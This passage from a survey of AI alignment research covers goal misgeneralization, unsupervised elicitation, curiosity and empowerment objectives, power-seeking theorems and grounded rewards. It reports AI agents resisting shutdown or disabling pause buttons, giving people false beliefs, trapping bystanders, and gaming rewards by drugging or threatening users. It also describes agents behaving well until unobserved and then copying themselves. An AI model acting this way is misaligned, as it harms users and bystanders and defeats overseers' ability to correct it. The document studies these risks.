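If separating cases are too rare, a designer can search for them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used an automated adversary that chooses training levels where the agent has high regret, meaning that its return falls far short of the best possible. A mouse that always runs to the corner has little regret when the cheese is there and a lot when it isn't, so the adversary shows it more levels with the cheese elsewhere. They prove that if an agent can see which level it is in, and its worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest achievable, then its return on any mixture of the available levels is within ε of the best possible.

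In the corner game, ordinary training failed when the cheese was outside the corner in 1 per cent of levels, while every version of this method worked. The strongest version worked in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 distinguished the goals, but a program had given it the exact best score for each level. When the method had to estimate that score from experience, it did worse than ordinary training in a game where the mouse collected keys to open chests.

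The method also needs a reliable reward in the cases it finds. The maze games provided one automatically, but a household robot would have to ask its owner. Even if the adversary discovered that rooms with hidden mess are the ones that matter, an owner who looked only from the doorway would still call them tidy.

Another approach is to let the agent ask for help when it is unsure. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) took a CoinRun agent that had learned to go right and let it hand control to an expert whenever its choice of action was unusually uncertain. This improved its results, but the agent mostly asked after it had passed the coin and reached the far wall. Asking at random moments worked better. Using a detector of unusual patterns in the agent's internal state to decide when to ask worked about as well as asking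 at random.

To find out what was missing, Trinh and colleagues trained two further programs on the test levels to decide when to ask. The one that received the screen image asked 11.4 per cent of the time when a coin was visible and never when there was none. The other received only the agent's internal state, and it asked more often without a coin (13.4 per cent) than with one (6.1 per cent), because it had learned to ask near ledges, where the coin often was. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent's internal state did not represent the coin at all, in which case the agent had no concept of a coin for a label to select.

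Experience of new situations can help an agent even without rewards. The 2023 replication tested ACE ("Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation"), which kept learning on levels with moved coins but received no reward information there. *CoinRun* reports that ACE learned the right goal. Seeing the coin and the end of the level in different places shows an agent that they are two things, but not which one people care about.

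### Evidence from language models

Language models first learn by predicting text, much of which consists of people praising, complaining, apologising and explaining what went wrong. A language model should therefore contain a compact representation of what people value, if any system does. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner et al., 2025) tested how well such a model could perform a task without any labels for it.

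Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), gives the model a list of examples and a question, such as whether an answer is correct. It then searches for the set of labels with the highest score:

score = α × Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labelled examples) − number of contradictions

Here xᵢ is an example, yᵢ is its label, and P is the probability the model gives that label when shown all the other examples and their labels. The first term is high when the labels follow a pattern that the model can use to predict them. The second term excludes trivial solutions, such as giving every example the same label, and α sets the balance between the two terms.

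Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims: lying is more harmless than honesty, honesty is more harmless than lying, cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and writing correct code is more harmless than cheating. Exactly one claim in each opposite pair should be true, which leaves four ways to label the list. The labeling "false, true, false, true" is the most predictable for a model that has learned what "harmless" means.

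The search begins with about eight random labels. It then adds or revises one label at a time, repairs any contradictions, and keeps changes that raise the score. Early on, it also accepts some changes that lower the score, which helps it escape a poor start. The researchers then train the model on the labels the search found. The table compares the resulting accuracy with that of training on existing labels and that of CCS, an older method that relies on logical consistency alone.

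| Task | ICM | Existing labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a maths problem correct? | 77.0% | 78.1% | 67.0% |
| Is this claim true or a common misconception? | 90.9% | 92.0% | 63.0% |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0% | 65.5% | 53.0% |
| Which blog post did a man write? | 79.7% | 80.5% | – |

The existing labels were correct answers from the datasets, except for helpfulness, where a single paid annotator gave each label. People guessed the blog authors correctly only 60 per cent of the time, so the model was using knowledge that human labellers could not have given it.

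The researchers also trained an assistant based on Claude Sonnet 4. They used ICM to label which response in each of 5,000 pairs was more helpful, harmless and honest, then trained a reward model on those labels. After reinforcement learning with this reward model, the assistant scored as well on average as one trained with Anthropic's own human labels. It scored higher on conversation and safety but lower on maths and coding. These scores came from another reward model, so the comparison has the weaknesses of any proxy.

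ICM failed completely on a preference that the model had no basis for predicting. Wen and colleagues built pairs of poems in which only one mentioned the sun, and defined that poem as better. When simply asked which poem was better, the model did no better than chance. The household robot would have the same difficulty with an owner who wants a particular chair to face the window. A language model may already have learned that people dislike broken vases, so the owner can save the fifty answers for preferences like the chair's position.

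*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical account of such methods, treating the pretrained model as a Bayesian prior. Many rules fit a small set of labels, and the method favors those that are most probable under the pretrained model. The information about values therefore comes from the pretraining text, and the search extracts it.

A pattern can be natural to the model without being the one people meant. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built datasets with a prominent feature unrelated to truth, which misled every prompting and probing method they studied. Some methods also did worse when one label was much more common than the other, and many were too confident about questions of what ought to be done. Combining several predictors helped with some misleading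 features. Canavan and colleagues conclude that no technique reliably handled all the challenges, and that earlier tests on idealised data may have been too optimistic. Without correct labels to compare against, developers might not notice such a failure.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei) applies ICM to three benchmarks of moral judgment, partly because people with different moral frameworks disagree about the correct labels. Coherence does not settle that disagreement, because several moral outlooks can each be coherent. ICM will favour the outlook whose labels the model predicts best, which may not be the owner's.

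### Agents that have not learned from human text

Rival concepts are also a problem for agents that don't learn from text. The proofs by Friedl and Abdel Sadek and their colleagues apply to agents that learn from images or sensors too, and the CoinRun agents were trained without any text. Any robot that learns from an owner's labels needs correct labels for some cases that separate the rival concepts. Its earlier training may also influence which concept the labels select.

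ICM's accuracy would probably not carry over to the robot. If the robot applied the same search to its own recordings, it could find coherent ways to sort them, perhaps into heavy and light objects or open and closed doors, but it would have no special reason to sort them by what the owner wants. The language model could choose the right pattern for "harmless" because people had used that word in its training text.

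A robot that learns to predict the people around it would fall somewhere between the CoinRun agents, which learned from reward in a world without people, and the language models, which learned from text. It could observe that its owner hurries to catch a falling vase but not a falling cushion, and might form a concept that covers both reactions. However, its data would come from one household and include few explanations of why people acted as they did. Neither earlier case tests whether such a robot would form a compact concept of what its owner wants. Young children learn a lot from a few corrections before they can read, but innate social drives may help them by making other people's reactions important from the start. A robot has no such drives unless its designer builds them in.

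## Intrinsic motivation and the risks of curiosity and empowerment

Designers build drives into agents, though seldom social ones. *Intrinsic motivation* is reward that an agent generates for itself, independent of any outside task, such as reward for finding something new or keeping its options open. Researchers use it mainly because outside reward can be too rare to learn from. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) placed an agent in a simulated maze of nine rooms, with a goal in the room furthest from the agent's starting point. An agent rewarded only at the goal did not reach it in any trial, so it had nothing to learn from. With an added reward for curiosity, the agent typically learned to reach the goal every time.

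An intrinsic reward contains no information about what people want, but it changes which experiences an agent collects. This can be very useful for a robot whose owner will answer only fifty questions. The reward also changes what the robot does to its owner's flat while collecting those experiences.

### Curiosity, state entropy and empowerment

*Prediction-error curiosity* rewards the agent for being wrong about what happens next. In the version Burda and colleagues used, a network φ turns each observation x into a list of features, a second network f predicts the next features from the current observation and action, and the reward is the squared error:

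r = ‖f(xₜ, aₜ) − φ(xₜ₊₁)‖²

As f learns how one room works, the error there falls, and the agent earns more by going somewhere else.

*State-entropy exploration* rewards the agent for spreading its time evenly. If d(s) is the share of its time that a policy spends in state s, the agent maximises

H(d) = −Σ d(s) log₂ d(s)

A robot that divides its time equally among four rooms scores 2 bits of entropy. One that spends 97 per cent of its time in the kitchen and 1 per cent in each of the other rooms scores 0.24 bits. PEBBLE rewards an agent for moving away from states it has already recorded, which is a practical way to reward higher entropy.

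*Empowerment*, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005, measures how much influence an agent's actions have over the states it can reach later:

E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s)

Here I is *mutual information*, the number of bits that knowing the action A reveals about the later state S′, and the maximum runs over all ways of choosing actions. If each action fully determines the later state, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinct states the agent can reach. An agent that can reach eight states then has three bits of empowerment, and an agent in a locked room with two reachable states has one. An agent that lands in one of eight states at random, whatever it does, has zero bits.

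Burda and colleagues trained agents on curiosity alone in 54 simulated environments and checked the game scores, which the agents had never seen. The curious agent outscored a randomly acting one in 75 per cent of the Atari games when it used features that captured what it could affect. In Super Mario Bros., a curious agent discovered 11 levels. Breakout, where a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, shows why curiosity can raise scores. Long runs leave complicated brick patterns that are hard to predict, while losing resets the wall to its familiar state, so the agent tried to avoid losing. In a few games, though, curiosity led to lower scores than random play.

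The researchers suggest that curiosity suits these games because designers lay them out to lead players from one new thing to the next. If so, the knowledge of what people want came from the designers. A flat has no such design, and a curious robot in one can earn a burst of reward for breaking a vase because it has never seen one break.

### Attraction to unpredictable noise

Prediction error falls only when the model can learn to predict better. A common variant of the prediction-error reward is *surprisal*, −log₂ of the probability that the model assigned to what happened. If a television shows one of 256 images at random, the best possible model gives each a probability of 1/256, so the agent receives a reward of 8 bits at every step for as long as it watches. A new room may give a larger reward at first, but if it contains no randomness, the reward falls towards zero as the model learns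 to predict it.

Burda and colleagues turned this *noisy-TV problem*, a familiar thought experiment, into a real test by putting a television in the nine-room maze and giving the agent an extra action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, although in long runs the agents sometimes learned to reach the goal consistently. The researchers had not seen the problem in their games, so its importance depends on how noisy the environment is.

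*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) describes attempts to stop curious agents from getting stuck on unpredictable noise. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed prediction error as a reward in 1991, soon suggested rewarding the reduction in error instead, since error on pure noise doesn't fall. In 2017, Deepak Pathak and colleagues had the agent predict only features that it could affect. This excludes a television that changes by itself, but not one that the agent controls with a remote.

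A later method, *random network distillation*, makes predictions about each observation itself instead of the future. A network with fixed random weights turns the observation into numbers, and a second network learns to predict them. The error is large mainly for unfamiliar observations. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) points out that a few images in random order would only briefly distract an agent rewarded for this error, but an endless supply of new ones could distract it forever.

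The same paper describes a way to turn curiosity into potential shaping, with the prediction error as the potential. The robot then gains reward when it turns towards the television and loses it when it turns away. If the error stays at 10 while it watches and γ is 0.9, each further step gives a reward of 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1, so the robot no longer gains reward by continuing to watch.

State entropy has a similar weakness to curiosity if the state includes the picture on the screen, because each image counts as a separate state. Empowerment doesn't have this weakness, because the robot's actions don't affect a random picture. But a remote control that reliably selects any of 256 channels gives the robot 8 bits of empowerment, even if nobody wants to watch any of them.

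People are often the least predictable part of a home. A robot rewarded for prediction error could discover that hiding its owner's keys produces reactions its model cannot predict. It would then provoke the owner for the same reason that a curious agent in the noisy-TV problem keeps pressing the remote, which is that each press produces something it cannot predict.

### Exploration that cannot be undone

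Much of reinforcement learning theory assumes an *ergodic* environment, in which an agent can get from any state to any other and so recover from every mistake. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) drops this assumption and examines what happens to an agent that is certain to learn the best behaviour eventually.

Let V*(h) be the highest expected return available after history h, and V^π(h) the return that the agent's policy π will achieve from there, both scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if

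V*(hₜ) − V^π(hₜ) → 0 as t → ∞, with probability 1

in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. Such an agent cannot rule out any of these environments in advance. The theorem also needs the *No Heaven* assumption, that no course of action in the actual environment brings nearly maximal reward forever. It then follows that, for any event at all, the event either happens or becomes inaccessible, with probability 1. "Inaccessible" means that after some point the agent never again has a recognisable opportunity to cause the event.

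The proof relies on such an agent having to try everything infinitely often. Its reward always leaves room for improvement, so it can never rule out that some neglected course of action has become better. Suppose one course of action has a 1 per cent chance of destroying the agent each time it is tried. The chance of surviving 500 attempts is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7 per cent, and the agent will keep trying, so it survives only if the opportunity disappears. Cohen and colleagues call that outcome incapacitation, because a capable agent in the real world normally has some way to destroy itself.

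The event could also be that the vase breaks. With this guarantee, either the vase eventually breaks or a household robot eventually loses every chance of breaking it. The robot can still be optimal after the vase breaks, because optimality compares its policy only with the best policy from its present position. An agent in a trap is therefore optimal if no other policy would do better from inside the trap.

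The theorem shows that an agent cannot be certain of finding the best behaviour in every possible world and also stay safe in a dangerous one. To stay safe, it has to rule out some actions before trying them, which requires knowledge from elsewhere. The theorem does not imply that a trained robot will break everything it can, because real agents are not guaranteed to find the best behaviour and most stop exploring early.

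Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee that learns from a mentor. When Mentee expects to learn enough from exploring, it lets the mentor choose the actions. In the limit, it performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it hands over control falls to zero. The mentor's choices show the robot what a sensible person would not try, but making them takes the owner much more time than giving a yes-or-no answer.

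### The pull towards keeping options

Agents without any internal reward may also have reason to keep their options open. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner et al., 2021) formalizes this idea. It defines an agent's power in a state, roughly, as the best return the agent could get from there, averaged over many possible reward functions.

For example, suppose a household robot can let its owner switch it off for good, or stay on and settle permanently in one of three rooms. Each of the four final states has an independent random reward, and γ is so close to 1 that only the final state matters. Each state is then equally likely to be the best, so staying on is optimal for three-quarters of the reward functions.

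The general theorems apply to environments with a symmetry in which the options after one action include a copy of the options after another, plus more. If the rewards in any reward function are shuffled among the states, at least as many of the shuffled versions favour the larger set of options as favour the smaller one. Avoiding shutdown is a common case, because an agent usually has fewer options when it is off.

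Critics object that these results describe optimal policies, whereas training produces imperfect ones. A trained agent may not pursue its reward in new situations, as happened with the CoinRun agents. Designers also do not choose reward functions at random, and counting reward functions does not give the probability that training leads to any of them. Turner and colleagues noted that learned policies are rarely optimal and that their theorems do not prove that future advanced systems will seek power. In 2022 Turner and Prasad Tadepalli showed that optimality is not essential, because similar results hold for any decision procedure that a change of parameters can redirect towards many different outcomes. This answers the objection about optimality better than the one about probability, because it still counts parameter settings without establishing which ones training will find.

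None of these objections helps with a robot rewarded for its own empowerment. Such a robot gains directly from disabling its off switch, because it cannot influence anything while it is off.

### Increasing the person's empowerment instead

If influence over the future is useful for almost any goal, a robot could try to increase its owner's influence and leave the owner to decide how to use it. The robot would then not need to know whether its owner is rational or anti-rational, which it cannot determine from behaviour alone.

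Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, train an assistant to maximise

effective empowerment = E[ Σ γᵗ I(aₜᴴ; s⁺ | sₜ) ]

where aₜᴴ is the person's action at step t and s⁺ is the state at a random later time. The word "effective" means that the mutual information depends on how the person actually behaves. The original definition takes a maximum over every way the person could behave, which is harder to estimate.

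The algorithm learns two predictors of later states, one that knows the person's latest action and one that does not. The assistant's reward is the difference between their log-probabilities for the state that followed:

log₂ [ P(s⁺ | s, aᴴ) / P(s⁺ | s) ]

Suppose that when the owner presses a switch, a door is later open 90 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent overall. If the owner presses the switch and the door is later open, the assistant receives a reward of log₂(0.9/0.45) = 1 bit. If the assistant always opened the door regardless of the switch, the two probabilities would be equal and the reward would be zero. The objective therefore favours help that gives the owner's actions more influence over what happens later. A robot that washes the dishes unasked receives a reward only if clean dishes give the owner more of that influence.

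Myers and colleagues also prove a link between empowerment and what the person achieves:

√(effective empowerment) ≤ (β / e) × J

J is the person's average reward with the assistant's help, β measures how reliably the person picks better actions, and e is about 2.72. High empowerment guarantees a minimum average reward. The proof assumes a long horizon, a Boltzmann-rational person who can eventually reach every state, and possible reward functions spread uniformly over the states. J averages over all these reward functions, so the result guarantees little to an owner with particular wishes.

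In a grid world test, the assistant could move blocks out of a simulated person's way. With two blocks, the new method did about as well as an earlier approach called AvE, though it learned more slowly. AvE estimates empowerment from how widely random behaviour spreads out. With more blocks, up to ten, AvE did worse than an assistant acting at random, while the new method earned significantly more reward. The researchers then tested the method in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, with a program trained by imitation playing the person. The table gives the average reward in three kitchens.

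| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferring the reward | AvE | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The assistant scored 21 to 40 per cent more than a random one. In one recording, it waited for the person to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another to the same pot, although a second pot was nearly full. Neither earlier method clearly beat a random assistant in any kitchen, so these comparisons show more about how weak those methods are than about how close the new one comes to good help.

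Myers and colleagues list several limits. The assistant learns by trial and error, and it has to observe the person's actions and share their view of the state. An assistant that can restrict what it observes may be able to hack its reward. They did not test the assistant with real people. They also warn that empowerment can conflict with what a person wants. For example, a couple who have a child give up many possible holidays, but an assistant should not try to stop them from having the child.

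### Influence that serves no goal

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) shows how far empowerment can differ from the ability to achieve goals. In its example, a person has one of four possible goals and three steps to act. The robot can choose between an interface that connects the person's actions to the goals and a board of seven switches that leaves all four goals out of reach.

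With the board, the person can flip one of seven switches or do nothing at each of three steps. That gives 8³ = 512 distinguishable histories, or 9 bits of empowerment. With the useful interface, the person can reach any of the four goals at any of the three steps, or reach none, which gives 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 histories, or 3.70 bits. A robot that maximises empowerment picks the board, even though the useful interface lets the person achieve any of the four goals with certainty.

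Effective empowerment partly avoids this mistake, because switches that a person ignores don't count towards it. But if an owner always does the same thing in a given situation, knowing the action adds nothing to knowing the situation, so the mutual information is zero. If the owner makes tea at four every day, the robot earns no reward at that moment, however smoothly the kettle works.

Information measures also don't measure whether the person gets the right result. Suppose one button should switch on the lamp and another should open the blinds, and each works 90 per cent of the time. If someone swaps the wires, the outcome still gives just as much information about which button the owner pressed. But an owner who wants the lamp on never gets it, at least until they learn about the swap.

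Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the measures in 50,000 random one-step situations where every outcome was a possible goal, which ruled out useless switches and crossed wires. The agreement between empowerment and a score that rises with goal achievement was 0.58, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Even in these favourable conditions, maximising one would often mean choosing a different situation than maximising the other.

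### Harm to bystanders

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) tests how an assistant that serves only one person affects someone else in the same space, as a household robot might affect its owner's flatmate. The environments are five-by-five grids with walls and movable boxes. A simulated user and a simulated bystander each walk to a goal square, earn a point, and get a new goal. The assistant can move boxes and learns either to maximise the user's effective empowerment or to help the user reach an inferred goal.

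The researchers measure the bystander's loss as

D = J(bystander, random assistant) − J(bystander, trained assistant)

where J is the discounted sum of the bystander's effective empowerment over an episode, looking three steps ahead each time. The assistant *disempowers* the bystander if D is positive. Relative reachability would miss some of these losses, because a state can remain reachable even when the bystander's own actions no longer decide whether it comes about.

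The table shows how often this happened in 100 random layouts for each kind of assistant.

| What the assistant can do | Maximises user's empowerment | Infers user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push neighbouring boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull neighbouring boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The definition counts any loss, however small. An assistant equally likely to help or harm the bystander would score about 50 per cent, so most of these rates do not show that the trained assistants were worse for bystanders than a random one, though the 96 per cent rate does. The two objectives differed significantly only for the assistants in the last two rows, which suggests that the choice of objective matters more as assistants become more capable.

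Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant working towards the user's goal treats the bystander's movements as interference and freezes the bystander to stop it. The empowerment assistant assumes that everyone else moves at random when it calculates the user's options, so it already allows for the bystander's movements and gains less from stopping them. If this explanation is right, the low figure of 27 per cent depends on this simplification, not on any concern for the bystander.

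In the layouts with the largest losses, one assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal square for the rest of the episode. Another built a narrow passage out of boxes and stayed in it. A third left the bystander trapped in a corner because moving the box would not have benefited the user.

The researchers tried rewarding the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They tested this remedy on 110 new layouts, in 106 of which an assistant serving only the user had disempowered the bystander. The joint objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. It also raised the bystander's reward and significantly lowered the user's. The sum weights both people equally, which is itself a judgment about how much the user's convenience matters relative to the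 bystander's. The assistant also has to know what actions every bystander can take.

### An objective for many people

In August 2026, Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, proposed an objective for a system that affects a whole population. It replaces mutual information with the ability to achieve goals. For each person h and each possible goal g, the system estimates C, the discounted probability that the person would reach g if they tried, given their habits and mistakes. The person's power is

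I(h) = log₂ Σ C(h, g)^ζ

where the sum runs over all possible goals. The parameter ζ (zeta) is greater than 1, which favours reliable options. With ζ at 2, a choice between two certain outcomes is worth log₂ 2 = 1 bit. A choice between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes that the person can each reach half the time, is worth log₂(4 × 0.25) = 0 bits.

The next formula combines everyone's power at one moment:

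P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI(h))

The sum runs over people, and ξ (xi) sets how strongly the objective protects those with the least power. Heitzig and Potham derive both formulas from axioms. One axiom requires P to rise when power moves from a more powerful person to a less powerful one, as long as their order does not reverse. Another requires that adding an all-powerful person leaves P unchanged. They then combine P over time and over uncertain futures, and the robot favours actions that raise the result without always choosing the action with the highest result.

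Suppose ξ is 1 and two people each have one bit, meaning a single choice between two options. The sum is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. If the robot takes away one person's choice, that person alone contributes 2⁰ = 1, so no gain for the other can make up for it. With three people, gains to the others can outweigh the loss. The sum starts at 1.5, and if one person loses their only choice while the other two go from two options to eight, it falls to 1 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1.25, which counts as an improvement. In general, a person's last choice is safe from gains to k others only if k is at most 2^ξ − 1. To protect it against gains to eight billion people, ξ would have to be about 33.

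Heitzig and Potham prove how a robot with this objective behaves in several toy models. The robot offers about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1) options to a person with rationality β, or 19 if β is 3 and ζ is 2, because the person would make too many mistakes with a longer menu. If a patient person gives the wrong order 10 per cent of the time, the robot asks for one confirmation before it acts. It also makes binding commitments about how it will respond to commands, because this helps people plan.

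The results about shutdown are less reassuring. In most cases the robot lets people pause it but disables a button that would destroy it, because its destruction would permanently reduce their power. In one numerical example, the owner has a power of 100 bits with the robot's help and 90 without it. If the robot expects the owner to pause it in more than about one step in eleven, it disables the pause button too. Heitzig and Potham also expect that the robot might sometimes give people false beliefs about each other when this helps them coordinate, and might gain more power for itself than it gives to people. They say it is unclear whether these effects are undesirable, since they occur only when they increase human power as the formula measures it. But this defence depends on the formula capturing what matters about power, and Heitzig and Potham themselves write that their measures will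 almost certainly miss something important.

The 2026 paper leaves experiments to a companion paper. An earlier version of the objective has had one small test, reported in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025). The test used a grid world with one robot and one simulated person behind a locked door. The robot treated every open square as a possible goal for the person. In all five training runs, it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. This shows that the objective can produce useful help even when the robot doesn't know the person's actual goal. The test included only one person, so it could not assess the part of the objective meant to ensure fairness between people.

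### What empowerment assumes about values

A robot that maximizes its owner's empowerment doesn't have to work out which goal the owner has at the moment, but its designer still has to decide which differences in the world count as options. If the list of possible goals contains ten kinds of tea, a robot that guarantees all ten gives its owner log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits. A robot that guarantees one kind of tea, a visit to the owner's daughter and time to finish a book gives only 1.6 bits. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the measure can be distorted when some goals have many more variations than others. Their alternative is to count every state as a goal, but the result then depends on how finely the robot's model divides up the world.

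The designer also decides whose options count. Myers and colleagues empower one person, Yang and colleagues tried weighting two people equally, and Heitzig and Potham use a parameter, ξ, to set how much one person's loss weighs against other people's gains. Observing the flat cannot settle these choices. An owner who asks the robot to lock away the cigarettes is giving up an option on purpose. Whether locking the cupboard increases the owner's power depends on whether "a day without smoking" is on the list of goals and on how often the robot expects the owner to give in.

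These assumptions are weaker than a full description of what the owner wants, and a few answers from the owner could improve them. Heitzig and Potham suggest replacing the sum over goals with a sum weighted by how likely the person is to have each goal, and updating the weights as the robot learns. The household robot could start by protecting its owner's ability to pursue almost anything, then use its fifty answers to learn that visiting the daughter matters more to the owner than having a tenth kind of tea.

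## Building rewards from measurements in the world under light user guidance

A robot that protects its owner's options leaves the owner to pursue most goals alone. But an owner who says "help me get fit" wants the robot to work towards one outcome for months, and training it to do this requires a reward that tracks the owner's fitness. Silver and Sutton propose building such rewards from measurements of the world and correcting them with occasional feedback from the user. This requires very little human feedback, and the dispute is over whether it is enough to keep the measurements tied to what the user wants.

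### Rewards based on consequences

People who train language models often rely on what Silver and Sutton call *prejudgement*. For example, an expert rates health advice before anyone has followed it. A *grounded reward* instead measures what happened afterwards. A fitness assistant could earn reward from its user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity, and a language tutor from exam results. People can also supply grounded rewards, for example by saying how a cake tasted after eating it rather than rating the recipe in advance.

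Silver and Sutton argue that judging an agent's actions before seeing their results limits it to strategies its raters already appreciate. One of their examples is AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 human proofs and generated 100 million more by working with a formal proving system. That system rejects any invalid step, so AlphaProof's reward measured almost exactly what its designers wanted, whereas no instrument measures a person's fitness that well.

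Many other signals in the world could serve as rewards, such as costs, sales, likes, pain and energy use, but no single one suits every user. Silver and Sutton therefore suggest a neural network that takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment, and outputs the reward. If the user wants help learning Spanish, the network might return exam results. If the user wants to get fitter, it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps. Users also report how satisfied they are, and the network is fine-tuned on these reports.

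### Optimising at two levels

Silver and Sutton describe this as *bi-level optimisation*, meaning one optimisation inside another. They give no formulas, but in a simple version the reward at step t is a weighted sum of measurements:

r(t) = w₁m₁(t) + w₂m₂(t) + …

The network chooses the weights w to suit the user's goal. The agent then looks for the policy that earns the most reward under those weights, while the system around it looks for the weights whose policy satisfies the user most:

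Lower level: π(w) = the policy that maximises E[ Σ γᵗ r(t) ]
Upper level: choose w to maximise E[ the user's satisfaction with π(w) ]

Suppose a fitness assistant scores steps, sleep and resting heart rate on a scale where 1 is a healthy improvement. It starts with weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and compares two plans:

| Plan | Steps | Sleep | Heart rate | Reward at first | Reward after feedback |
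|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hard run before dawn every day | 3 | −1 | 1 | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| A brisk walk and an early night | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The assistant first recommends the runs. The user is exhausted and reports low satisfaction, so the upper level changes the weights to 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The walk now has a higher reward than the runs, so the assistant recommends it instead, without anyone telling it to.

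If the user gives one rating a week, fifty ratings take almost a year to collect, and a tracker records about half a million minutes in that time. Each rating covers a whole week and does not show which weight was wrong. A rating can also come too early. A user who hates the first month of a good training plan may rate it badly before their heart rate improves, and the upper level would then steer the assistant away from the plan. Silver and Sutton want agents that accept worse short-term results for long-term success, so the system would have to learn when to discount a complaint, which requires more information about the user.

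In a footnote, Silver and Sutton offer another view of the scheme, in which the user's feedback is the agent's overall reward and the agent builds a reward from measurements to increase the user's feedback. The agent itself then gains from higher ratings, however it gets them, whereas in the two-level version the agent that acts in the world maximises only the measurements and a separate process reads the ratings.

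### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agrees with Silver and Sutton that powerful AI will probably learn mostly from experience. But Byrnes, who works on the safety of such agents, expects this scheme to produce one that doesn't care whether people live or die. The argument has four steps:

- An agent can game every reward function that the network could choose.
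- Searching among these reward functions therefore cannot find a safe one.
- The agent can also game the user's approval, by putting pressure on the user.
- Correcting the agent afterwards fails once the agent can plan around the correction.

For the fitness goal, Byrnes imagines an agent that attaches the user's step tracker to a paint shaker or drugs the user to increase sleep. The agent could also force the user to exercise under threat of death. The measurements may then be accurate and the user may really become fitter, but no fitness measurement includes the user's freedom. An agent with five years to improve someone's Spanish could bribe the examiner or steal money in case it is useful for lessons.

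These are examples, not a proof. Byrnes challenges readers to write a reward function that supports human well-being, and promises to show how an agent could game it. The theorem by Skalse and colleagues supports a weak version of this step, but does not show that training will find a harmful policy or that the result will be a disaster.

Changing the weights may not help. Byrnes calls a space of a hundred such weights a "100-dimensional snake pit", and the fitness example shows the problem with three. Suppose the assistant has a trick for each measurement that raises it by 6 and leaves the other two unchanged: the paint shaker for steps, a sedative for sleep and a drug that slows the heart. The walk earns 1 under any weights that add up to 1. One of the three weights must be at least a third, so there is always a trick that earns at least 2. If the user finds the tracker on the paint shaker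 and complains, the upper level can reduce the weight on steps, but this makes the sedative more attractive.

Byrnes admits that this reading of the proposal may be wrong. Silver and Sutton's network could be much more flexible than a weighted sum. For instance, it could count steps only while the tracker is on the user's wrist. A flexible enough network could even represent what the user wants, so one of its possible reward functions would be safe. The system would still have to find that function, and a user who feels rested gives the same rating whether the assistant has improved their sleep or secretly drugged them. Byrnes thinks that adding a learning process inside the reward function changes how the system games its reward but doesn't stop it from doing so.

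An agent can also raise its reward more directly, by acting on the user. If the reward depends on ratings, the agent can threaten the user until the ratings improve. If it depends on signs of happiness and distress, the agent can alter the person who shows them. The two-level version gives the acting agent less reason to pressure the user, because ratings affect only its future reward function. But an agent that plans far ahead may foresee that a bad rating will lead to new weights, under which its successor will stop pursuing its present goal, and so have a reason to prevent that rating.

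Developers now deal with such problems by training an agent, watching what it does, and changing the reward or the environment if they don't like the result. Byrnes expects this to work well until an agent can plan around a likely shutdown, as someone who expects the cafeteria to be closed brings a packed lunch. Such an agent could behave well until no one is watching, then copy itself elsewhere. Earlier failures might serve as a warning, but Byrnes fears that developers would fix the visible symptom and carry on.

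A delay in the learning process adds to this. An agent judges a plan with its value function before acting, and the reward corrects that function only afterwards. This is soon enough for most mistakes because, as Byrnes notes in the comments, an agent that never stops learning quickly becomes familiar with any new situation it enters. The exceptions are actions it cannot undo and situations it deliberately avoids. If the plan is to rewrite the reward function, the value function may never be corrected.

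Byrnes considers rewarding only short-term progress, such as fitness over the next hour. An agent with such a goal would have little reason to seize control of anything, but it also could not make the long-term plans that Silver and Sutton want from it.

### Why good behaviour might not last

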